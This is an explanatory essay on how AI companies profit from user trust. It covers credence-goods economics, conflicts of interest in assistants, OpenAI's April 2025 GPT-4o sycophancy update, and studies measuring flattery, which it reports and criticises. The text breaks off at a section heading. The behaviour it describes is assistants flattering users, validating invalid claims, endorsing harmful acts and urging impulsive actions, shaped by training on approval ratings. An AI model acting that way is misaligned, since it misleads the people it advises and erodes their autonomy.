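# How AI companies profit from user trust: assistants for money, scheduling and everyday decisions

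## How an assistant's maker profits from being trusted

An AI assistant is a computer program that advises people or acts for them in response to requests in ordinary language. Assistants range from general-purpose ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to narrower ones, such as a bank's customer chatbot. People ask them about money, health and work, and increasingly let them book, buy and schedule things. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 that found that ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users and that most of their messages were requests for information or practical guidance.

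Most assistants come from companies that need to earn money from them, and a company earns more when people take its assistant's advice, return to it and let it make decisions for them. People may do this because the assistant advises well or because it only seems to, and the company's accounts may look the same for a long time either way. Which kind of assistant a company has reason to build depends on who pays, whether users can recognise bad advice, how much it harms them, and how hard it is for them to leave.

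*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that converses in natural language and plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, over an extended period and in line with the user's expectations. That definition excludes a chatbot that only recommends a savings account. A broader definition suits this subject better, because the commercial problem starts with the recommendation.

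### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on an assistant without checking it. An assistant and the company behind it are trustworthy if their competence, and the fit between their interests and the user's, would justify that trust. People can trust a swindler and distrust an honest expert, so whether users trust an assistant is poor evidence of whether it is trustworthy.

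Relying on an assistant means acting on its advice or leaving a task to it. Users over-rely when they do this more than its competence or loyalty justifies. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite knowing enough to catch it, and of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. Under-reliance is harmful too, when people ignore good recommendations because they remember one error or overrate their own ability. People also often rely on tools they partly distrust, because doing so saves time.

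A company's figures for engagement (how much people use a product, in time, messages or visits) and retention (the share who come back after a day, a week or a month) measure reliance but don't show whether it was wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, finds a similar confusion in academic work between measuring reliance and measuring appropriate reliance.

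Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that a user who trusts an assistant is also trusting its developer, and that this trust is justified only if both are competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. The assistant must be able to do the job and must do it in line with what the user wants. The developer must have the skill to build such an assistant, and the motives and commitments to build it for the user's benefit.

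Some philosophers object that trusting software is a category error. They argue that trust responds to another party's motives and commitments, and a program has none, so a person can only rely on it, as they would on a bridge. Manzini and colleagues largely accept this point about inner states, but reply that people can trust a machine in a derived sense, by trusting the people who made it. That reply seems right for a commercial assistant, and it shifts the question to the maker's motives. Their example is a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, while its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. Such an assistant may be very good at booking, but it is not aligned with the user's interests, and the conversation may not reveal that.

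Companies do have a reason to serve users well, since that is how they win adoption and loyalty. But the same paper warns that this reason competes with profitability, and that users have little means of seeing what a company has optimised for. Its authors therefore want evidence from outside the conversation: from the assistant's design, from the company's practices and from third-party oversight. A hospital patient is in a similar position. She may know nothing of the surgeon's character and still have confidence in licensing and the law. (All six authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, whose own assistant raises the same question.)

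### Where the money comes from

With a subscription, the user pays for the assistant, usually by the month. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because the person who pays also gets the advice. But a subscriber may renew because the assistant was pleasant rather than useful, so there is still a risk of sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini and colleagues expect economic incentives to favour assistants that satisfy short-term wants, and they note that clicks and ratings are easier to optimise for than the preferences people would endorse on reflection.

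Advertisers pay the company to reach users near or inside the assistant's answers. Sellers who pay commissions do so only when the user buys something, opens an account or makes a booking. Commissions give the company a reason to encourage a purchase, even though the best advice about a phone, for example, is often to keep the old one, which earns no commission. A company can also use an assistant to sell its own products, as when a bank's chatbot suggests the bank's savings account to a customer who would earn more elsewhere. Trust makes all three arrangements more valuable, because a recommendation is worth more to a seller the less the user checks it.

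Storing years of a user's preferences, documents, linked accounts and calendar entries earns the company nothing in itself, but it protects income from every other source by raising the switching cost. This is what the user would lose in money, time or information by moving to a rival. Manzini and colleagues call the result material dependence. They imagine a visually impaired person who decides not to register for an assistance programme because an AI assistant already helps them find their way around a city. If the company later drops the feature, the user bears most of the loss.

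An adviser has a conflict of interest when it gains from advice that is not the best for the person who receives it. Steering occurs when that conflict shapes the advice, leading the user to choose what benefits the provider or a sponsor. Steering often costs the user money, but a user steered to a hotel as good as the one they would have picked loses none. They may still lose some autonomy, the capacity to decide and act on reasons and values they would endorse on reflection. *The Code That Binds Us* borrows a test from medical ethics, under which valid consent requires the capacity to consent, freedom from control by others, and enough information about the relevant facts. A user who does not know that the hotel paid for its place in the answer lacks some of that information.

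### Why bad advice is hard to spot

Economists sort goods by when a buyer learns their quality. A coat is a search good because a shopper can inspect it before paying. Wine is an experience good, since the buyer has to drink it to judge it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as medical treatment and car repair, whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after use. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers of such services still worry after they have paid the bill.

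The buyer of a credence good usually sees some result but cannot tell whether they needed what they got. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, use the example of a garage to show what can go wrong. The mechanic may replace more parts than the car needs (overtreatment), do too little to fix it (undertreatment), or bill for a filter he never changed (overcharging). The driver will notice if the car still does not run, but cannot tell an unnecessary new part from a necessary one by looking at it.

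Much advice is hard to judge even after someone has followed it. Suppose an assistant recommends an investment fund and the fund gains 6% in a year. To judge the advice, the saver would also need to know what a cheaper fund would have earned, how much risk this one ran, and whether paying off a loan would have been a better use of the money. Even bad advice can make money when markets rise. Recent papers treat AI advice as a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) discusses medical, financial and legal advice from AI systems as part of credence goods markets, and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) adds tax services and shopping assistants. Some of an assistant's help is easier to judge. Anyone can compare the price of a named kettle in a minute, and diners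 can tell by the end of a meal whether the restaurant was a bad choice.

Human experts exploit this advantage, and Dulleck and colleagues collect examples. In Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, prescriptions respond to the doctor's markup even after controlling for patients' health. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. That gap might have several causes, but it is what we would expect if surgeons are more careful with patients who can judge them. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) presents a model of a competitive market for such services in which there is no equilibrium without fraud.

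### What can keep a seller honest

Many mechanics are honest anyway, partly because they want the customer to come back. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when that motive is strong enough to keep a firm honest. They deliberately excluded other motives by assuming that no court enforces promises and that managers care only about wealth, not honesty. They also assumed that buyers discover the quality of what they bought and tell each other at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period.

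Even so, at the ordinary competitive price the firm cheats. Competition has pushed the price down to cost, so future honest sales bring no profit, and the firm has nothing to lose. Honesty requires a price far enough above cost that the firm would miss the income. Write H for the profit an honest firm makes each period, C for the profit from one period of cheating, and r for the interest rate per period. The stream of honest profits is worth H/r today and the single period of cheating is worth C/(1 + r), so the firm stays honest when

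C/H < (1 + r)/r.

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating for one period pays only if it earns more than 21 times the profit of an honest period.

This result is rather encouraging for assistants, because it implies that a company with a healthy margin on each user is safer to deal with than one with a thin margin, since it has more to lose. Adam Smith reasoned the same way in 1776 when he explained goldsmiths' wages by the precious metal entrusted to them. Money spent on a brand also gives a firm something to lose, since it cannot recover that money if customers leave.

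Klein and Leffler point out that a seller gains more from cheating, and needs a larger margin to stay honest, when customers share information imperfectly or when new, uninformed customers keep arriving. A fast-growing product constantly attracts new customers. Their model also assumes that buyers discover a good's quality after purchase, which may not happen with a credence good.

Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 participants, who played buyers and sellers in an artificial credence goods market. The experimenters varied whether sellers had to provide a quality sufficient for the buyer's problem (liability), whether buyers could verify the quality they received, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether they could choose among several sellers. Liability made a large difference, but letting buyers recognise sellers, which allows reputations to form,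 made little. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability sellers still frequently provided insufficient quality. Reputation had helped in earlier experiments by other researchers, which imitated an experience good.

A laboratory market is weak evidence about a famous company, because its buyers knew only their own history with a seller and no newspaper reported the results. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of good is a reason to doubt that repeat business alone will ensure sound advice.

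### Why people pay more for an adviser they trust

Trust also affects the price. Professional fund managers have long underperformed the market after fees, by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year in one widely cited estimate. Some studies put the shortfall near two points once brokers' and advisers' charges are included. Yet people keep hiring them. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) explain this by comparing financial advice to medicine. They argue that many people are too anxious to invest on their own, and that a manager they trust makes the risk bearable. In their account, this trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity and persuasive advertising rather than past returns.

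Their basic model has two equally able managers. Half the investors trust one more and half trust the other, and investors feel more anxiety when they take risk with the manager they trust less. In equilibrium each manager charges

fee = (θ/(1 + θ)) × (R/2),

where R is the expected return above that of a safe asset and θ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far investors differ in their trust between the managers. If everyone trusts both equally, θ is 0 and competition drives the fee to nothing. Suppose R is 6%. With θ at 0.5 the fee is 1% of the money invested, and with θ at 1 it is 1.5%, a quarter of the whole extra return.

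The fee in that formula depends on how much worse investors would feel with the other manager. Their general trust in managers affects how much they invest, but not the fee. For assistants, this suggests that if all of them had a reassuring manner, the market would grow but no company could charge more for it. A company would be able to charge more if users were attached to its assistant in particular.

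Clients in the model are better off with a manager, even after fees, because they earn returns they would otherwise have been too nervous to seek. This counts in favour of trusted advisers, and it probably applies to some people who would never have opened a savings account without a chatbot to talk them through it. (Shleifer and Vishny disclose that they co-founded a money management firm.) But if clients overrate a fashionable investment, the manager can charge a higher fee on it and they put more money in. Profit from that investment therefore rises with the square of the return they expect, quadrupling when the expected return doubles. A manager who corrected them would lose that extra profit. Wanting a long-term reputation as a skilled investor gives the manager only a weak incentive to correct them, because trusting clients are slow to move to a better performer.

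Some evidence supports parts of this. Gennaioli and colleagues cite a study in which investors who relied more on advice traded more and were more likely to hold products that salespeople had incentives to sell, though this correlation cannot establish that the advice was the cause. In a laboratory experiment, Weber, Germann and Loos, in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, had participants play a game that revealed how trustworthy others were, then let them invest through a manager. Participants took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy manager, even one who charged more.

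It is less certain that people feel the same about software, but they do not seem reluctant to take its advice. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones, 83% against 65%. The human advisers were other participants, and a qualified professional might have been followed more often.

### When steering pays

A small calculation puts these pieces together. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not an estimate for any company. Let b be what the company gains by steering a user, d the chance that the user notices, s the share of those who notice and then leave, and V the future profit the company expects from a user who stays. Steering pays when

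b > d × s × V.

The right-hand side is the profit the company should expect to lose. For example, the gain might be $40 and the future profit $300 per user.

| Chance of noticing (d) | Share who then leave (s) | Expected loss | Does steering pay for a gain of $40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $15 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | $75 | No |
| 50% | 20% | $30 | Yes |

In the second row, users are better informed, which makes steering them unprofitable. In the third row, they are just as well informed, but leaving is harder, so fewer of them go and steering is profitable again. With these values of b and V, steering stops being profitable when about 13% of steered users both notice and leave.

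The four quantities are linked. In Klein and Leffler's argument, a large V protects the user. A company can raise V by serving people well, but also by making it hard to leave, which lowers s. If stored data doubles V in the second row to $600 and cuts s to 20%, the expected loss falls from $75 to $60, even though each user is worth twice as much. Trust similarly raises V while lowering d, because trusting means not checking.

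Jones and colleagues offer the most direct evidence of how low d might be. Their participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to trust the model, and went along with the one that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

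The results may not carry over to decisions about pensions, because participants answered quiz questions and the first experiment drew on psychology undergraduates. But real steering could well be harder to catch. The unhelpful model was wrong every time, whereas a commercial assistant could be right about everything except the sponsored item. The feedback that helped participants also came within minutes. A saver may wait decades to see how a choice turned out, and even then won't see how the alternatives would have done.

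The inequality counts only the money the company loses when a steered user leaves. It omits the law, which can impose damages or fines and, in some professions, a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in another person's interest. The liability result from the credence goods experiment suggests that this omission is large. The inequality also omits professional norms and the values of staff, who may refuse to build a system that cheats people or may tell a reporter about it.

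Public scandal is the other big omission from the inequality, which is based on the assumption that no customer hears when another is cheated. Klein and Leffler assume that every customer hears about every act of cheating, and real markets lie somewhere between. If each steered user has a 10% chance of noticing, independently of the rest, the chance that none of 50 notices is about half of one percent. A company that steers millions of people should therefore expect many of them to suspect something. But users can't prove it from their own conversations alone, because an odd recommendation could be an honest mistake. To show a pattern, someone has to compare the answers that many users receive, or vary the sponsor and watch whether the advice changes.

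## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: tuning an assistant to be liked

An assistant can give worse advice without a sponsor paying for it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days after it had reached everyone. OpenAI had trained and tested the model partly on whether people liked its answers, and people liked flattering ones. No outside seller gained from the flattery, and it seems that nobody at OpenAI set out to make the model flatter people.

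OpenAI published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In November *The New York Times* published an investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts agree on most of what happened but differ slightly on how much the staff knew before the release.

### How OpenAI updated ChatGPT

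Each update began with a base model, which had learned from a large body of text but not yet learned to behave as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own responses to prompts, and the training system scored them and adjusted the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

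OpenAI calls these scores reward signals, and it used several at once. They measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it. The model learns from the combined score, so the weight on each signal matters as much as the choice of signals.

Engineers tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into a single candidate for review. Offline evaluations tested the candidate on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff held long conversations with the model to judge whether it felt helpful and respectful, which they called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B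 test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use.

An assistant that agreed too readily with well-meaning users could pass most of these checks. It could still solve equations, it gave no special help to criminals, and users might even prefer it in the A/B test. The vibe check was the step most likely to catch the problem, but its result was an opinion rather than a number.

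### What changed in April

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

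A toy example shows how a new signal can weaken an old one that nobody has touched. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share w of the weight and the main signal carries the rest, the totals are

honest = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

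The flattering reply scores higher when 0.6w is more than 0.2, which happens once ratings carry more than a third of the weight.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest reply |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Honest reply |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering reply |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.78 | Flattering reply |

The main signal gives the honest reply a higher score in every row, but its weight keeps shrinking. Near the one-third mark, a small change in the weights barely alters the totals but reverses which reply the training makes more likely. Changes that look harmless separately can also do damage together. If two teams each move 20% of the weight to measures of what users like, the flattering reply scores higher only once both changes are made.

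OpenAI did not publish its real weights. Real training also involves many replies to many prompts, so the shift would be less sudden than in the table. Training would favor flattery first on the questions where users enjoy it most, or where the main signal is worst at detecting it.

Sharma and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that sycophancy was prevalent across five AI assistants, and argued that human ratings may reward replies that validate the user. Later work suggests the effect is smaller and less consistent. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. In all three, the preferred and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable answer more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Some of that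 preference is harmless, because the user was right and the assistant should have agreed.

The exceptions are more worrying. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers in open conversations, the margin rose to 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, whose organisers recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, the margin for such claims was slightly negative. Chatbot Arena is probably the closer comparison to thumbs ratings, which come from ordinary users judging their own conversations.

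Removing the thumbs signal would not necessarily have solved the problem either. Companies also use language models to judge other models' replies, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who all did this work at Meta, trained a small model with such a judge. When the judge's scoring instructions emphasised values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions suppressed those values. The effect was modest and came from one model, but it did not depend on user ratings.

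### The decision to launch

According to OpenAI, the offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about tone and style. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

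The A/B test couldn't show that the model's advice had improved. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-ups among its measures, so a good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company said that the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Urging impulsive actions is probably the worst of these for an assistant that people consult about decisions.

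OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change in weighting should help with praise that grows tiresome after a week. It would do less about bad advice that people remain happy with, such as a recommendation to buy a fund that charges too much, which can satisfy a saver for years.

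### What the newspaper found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) tell the story largely from the employees' side in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, and a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went into A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of the standout version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

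OpenAI had mentioned "usage patterns" only as one of the things its A/B tests measure, but according to the newspaper, return visits played a much larger part. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company began measuring its audience in early 2023, which puzzled colleagues who didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

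The newspaper also reports that staff identified the problem before launch, whereas OpenAI said they had only sensed that something was wrong. According to the newspaper, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, called Model Behavior, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though the accounts could both be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal test reports. Some of the newspaper's sources were anonymous and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, so I would not treat either version as settled.

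OpenAI's account also makes the rollback sound more complete than Hill and Valentino-DeVries's does. OpenAI told users that the rollback had returned them to a version with more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, released in late March, and count it among the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It did not release GPT-5, which was less validating, until August.

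HH failed because its flattery was easy to notice. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, HH replied that the idea had potential. Public complaints about replies like this led OpenAI to act within a weekend. GG's milder flattery lasted longer, because public complaints can do little about flattery that people believe.

Some people believed much of what ChatGPT told them. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. These cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT. The April update, HH, was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain a pattern that the reporters trace through the spring and summer.

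### Whether return visits show that an assistant is useful

OpenAI described its incentives that August in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. It did not judge success by time spent or clicks, and said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. "Our goals are aligned with yours," the company wrote, reasoning that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will subscribe long term. This argument depends on revenue coming from users, which changes when a company sells advertising.

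This argument has some merit. Tracking minutes of use gives a company a reason to make answers long-winded, which tracking visits does not. People also abandon tools that plainly fail. A programmer whose assistant keeps producing broken code, for example, will soon try another one.

But HH is a counterexample from OpenAI's own product. If the four employees were right, the version that the company withdrew for being sycophantic brought more people back each day. A defender could reply that the test was short and that return rates would have fallen as users tired of the praise. That is possible, but the rollback ended the trial before anyone could find out.

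A test that compares return rates can favor a version of an assistant that helps fewer people, because it counts everyone who comes back, whatever their reason. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 people try each of two versions. With the old one, 500 return the next day because it solved their problem. The new one solves slightly fewer problems, so 480 return for that reason, but another 60 return because they enjoy the praise. The new version wins with a return rate of 54%, against 50% for the old one.

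Good answers can also reduce daily visits. Someone who gets a good answer about a tax form may have no reason to come back until next year, while someone who gets a bad one may return tomorrow with the same form. To tell usefulness from dependence, a company would need other evidence, such as whether the answers were right, whether people still stand by their decisions a month later, and whether they could manage without the assistant.

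Before HH, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often. But a company that judged its customers by usage would count many people who were doing badly among its best. The researchers suggested nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months before OpenAI announced such reminders in its August statement.

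Averages also hide rare cases. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, but their visits would barely change a company-wide return rate, and any increase they caused would count as success.

In October 2025, two months after the August statement, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees with access to the company's Slack, that he said OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set targets, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. The August statement had openly said that returns mattered, but Turley's account undercuts the claim that the goals were aligned. By his account, a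 version that was better for vulnerable users was worse for the business, although reduced flattery may not have been the reason, since GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately cut off access to GPT-4o. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, this caused the largest user backlash in the company's history. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had mishandled the rollout because it had assumed nearly everyone would welcome a better model. Within days he restored GPT-4o for paying customers because subscribers asked for it, even though OpenAI had admitted earlier that month that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

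OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). Business and education customers kept it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, 2026). The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred the model, because Altman had restored it only for paid accounts. If the share refers to all users, most of them could not choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number still using it at about 100,000 and found some of them trying to recreate it at home through OpenAI's developer service.

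Users who preferred GPT-4o could not keep it the way a customer can keep an old phone, because it ran on OpenAI's computers and no rival sold it. A psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed compared what the most attached users went through to losing a close relationship. Such a loss is a switching cost that would not appear in a list of stored documents and linked accounts.

Treating these users as dupes would be unfair. Some told OpenAI that they needed GPT-4o for particular work, such as creative ideas, and an adult may reasonably prefer a warm assistant to a curt one. Warmth is different from flattery, since a kind friend can still say that a plan is bad, but the two are harder to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

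OpenAI responded to the protests by making later models warmer and letting people choose a style such as "friendly". This gives users more control over tone but not necessarily more autonomy, because someone who picks "friendly" may not know whether they will also hear fewer objections to their plans.

### The Model Spec and current models

OpenAI had rules against sycophancy before the April update. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* described an expanded Model Spec in February 2025 that aimed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. About two months later, the update made it more sycophantic. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough and that it also needed to test whether its models met them.

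The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rests on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail people where they most need its abilities. The passage also warns against the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and acts on that. For example, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the decision remains the user's.

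That is a good description of an adviser who respects autonomy. It is a less reliable guide to what ChatGPT does, since OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

OpenAI has also changed the training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 language models, notes that the technical report for GPT-5 describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy. In the toy example, with 40% of the weight on ratings, the flattering reply scored only 0.04 higher than the honest one, so a slightly larger penalty would make the honest reply score higher again. The penalty works only as well as the system that detects flattery, and subtle flattery is harder to detect.

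There is some evidence of improvement. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5.3 Instant 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The scores measure overall compliance, not sycophancy specifically, and another OpenAI model did the grading. Guo and Wolfe also expected some increase simply because the rules had changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

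In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies 60 opening messages about decisions, such as how to divide an investment. Each message revealed which way the user was leaning. Every model, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend after 2024. This is milder than the gushing of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, and it isn't always a fault, because the user's first idea may be the better one. But the messages came in pairs that leaned in opposite directions on the same decision, so the models cannot have been responding only to the merits of each option.

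Their participants who chatted with a deliberately more sycophantic version rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so more flattery may not always bring more profit. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set sycophancy near the level that users like best. If so, companies have a commercial reason not to increase it further, but that level may already be well above the point where flattery starts to make the advice worse.

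Other research shows a different trend. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford study in which many known weaknesses of language models faded over time while their tendency to agree with users grew. The findings may differ because the teams defined sycophancy differently.

The rate of sycophancy also varies widely by subject. Anthropic reported in 2026, in a passage that Willison quotes on his weblog, that its assistant Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgements, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, users would struggle to check advice on these subjects.

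Memory may now contribute more to sycophancy than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. In 2025 OpenAI said that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profiles described invented people, and a commercial assistant may use its memories differently. Still, stored information makes an assistant harder to leave, and it may also make the assistant less likely to tell users they are wrong.

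## Three studies of what users reward

OpenAI's A/B test suggested that people return more often to a flattering model, but it could not show whether the flattery made their decisions worse. If it did no harm, return visits might be a fair measure of how much people enjoy a product. Stanford researchers have tested how flattering advice affects people's judgement, and a team that included Anthropic staff has compared risky conversations with users' ratings of them. A group led from Harvard Business School has studied chatbots that try to stop people from leaving.

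### How often models endorse what users did

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by comparing 11 language models with people. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. They added 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. For each model they calculated

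endorsement rate = replies that affirm the action / (replies that affirm it + replies that reject it).

On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The paper's chart shows this as a difference from the human rate, so the figure is probably in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The researchers used only Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models judged that the poster was not in the wrong 51% of the time. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts.

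The paper's headline finding is that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do. That is roughly the average of the three figures, and it is less informative than the separate results. On the Reddit posts, for example, the human rate was zero only because the researchers chose posts for which it was zero.

The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side, which was most of them. For a typical model, 885 of the 3,027 replies to the advice requests counted. The models therefore endorsed users in most of the replies that took a side, which does not show that they did so in most conversations. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists the models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The team tested them between March and August 2025, so the rates may not describe current assistants.

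### What an affirming reply did to people

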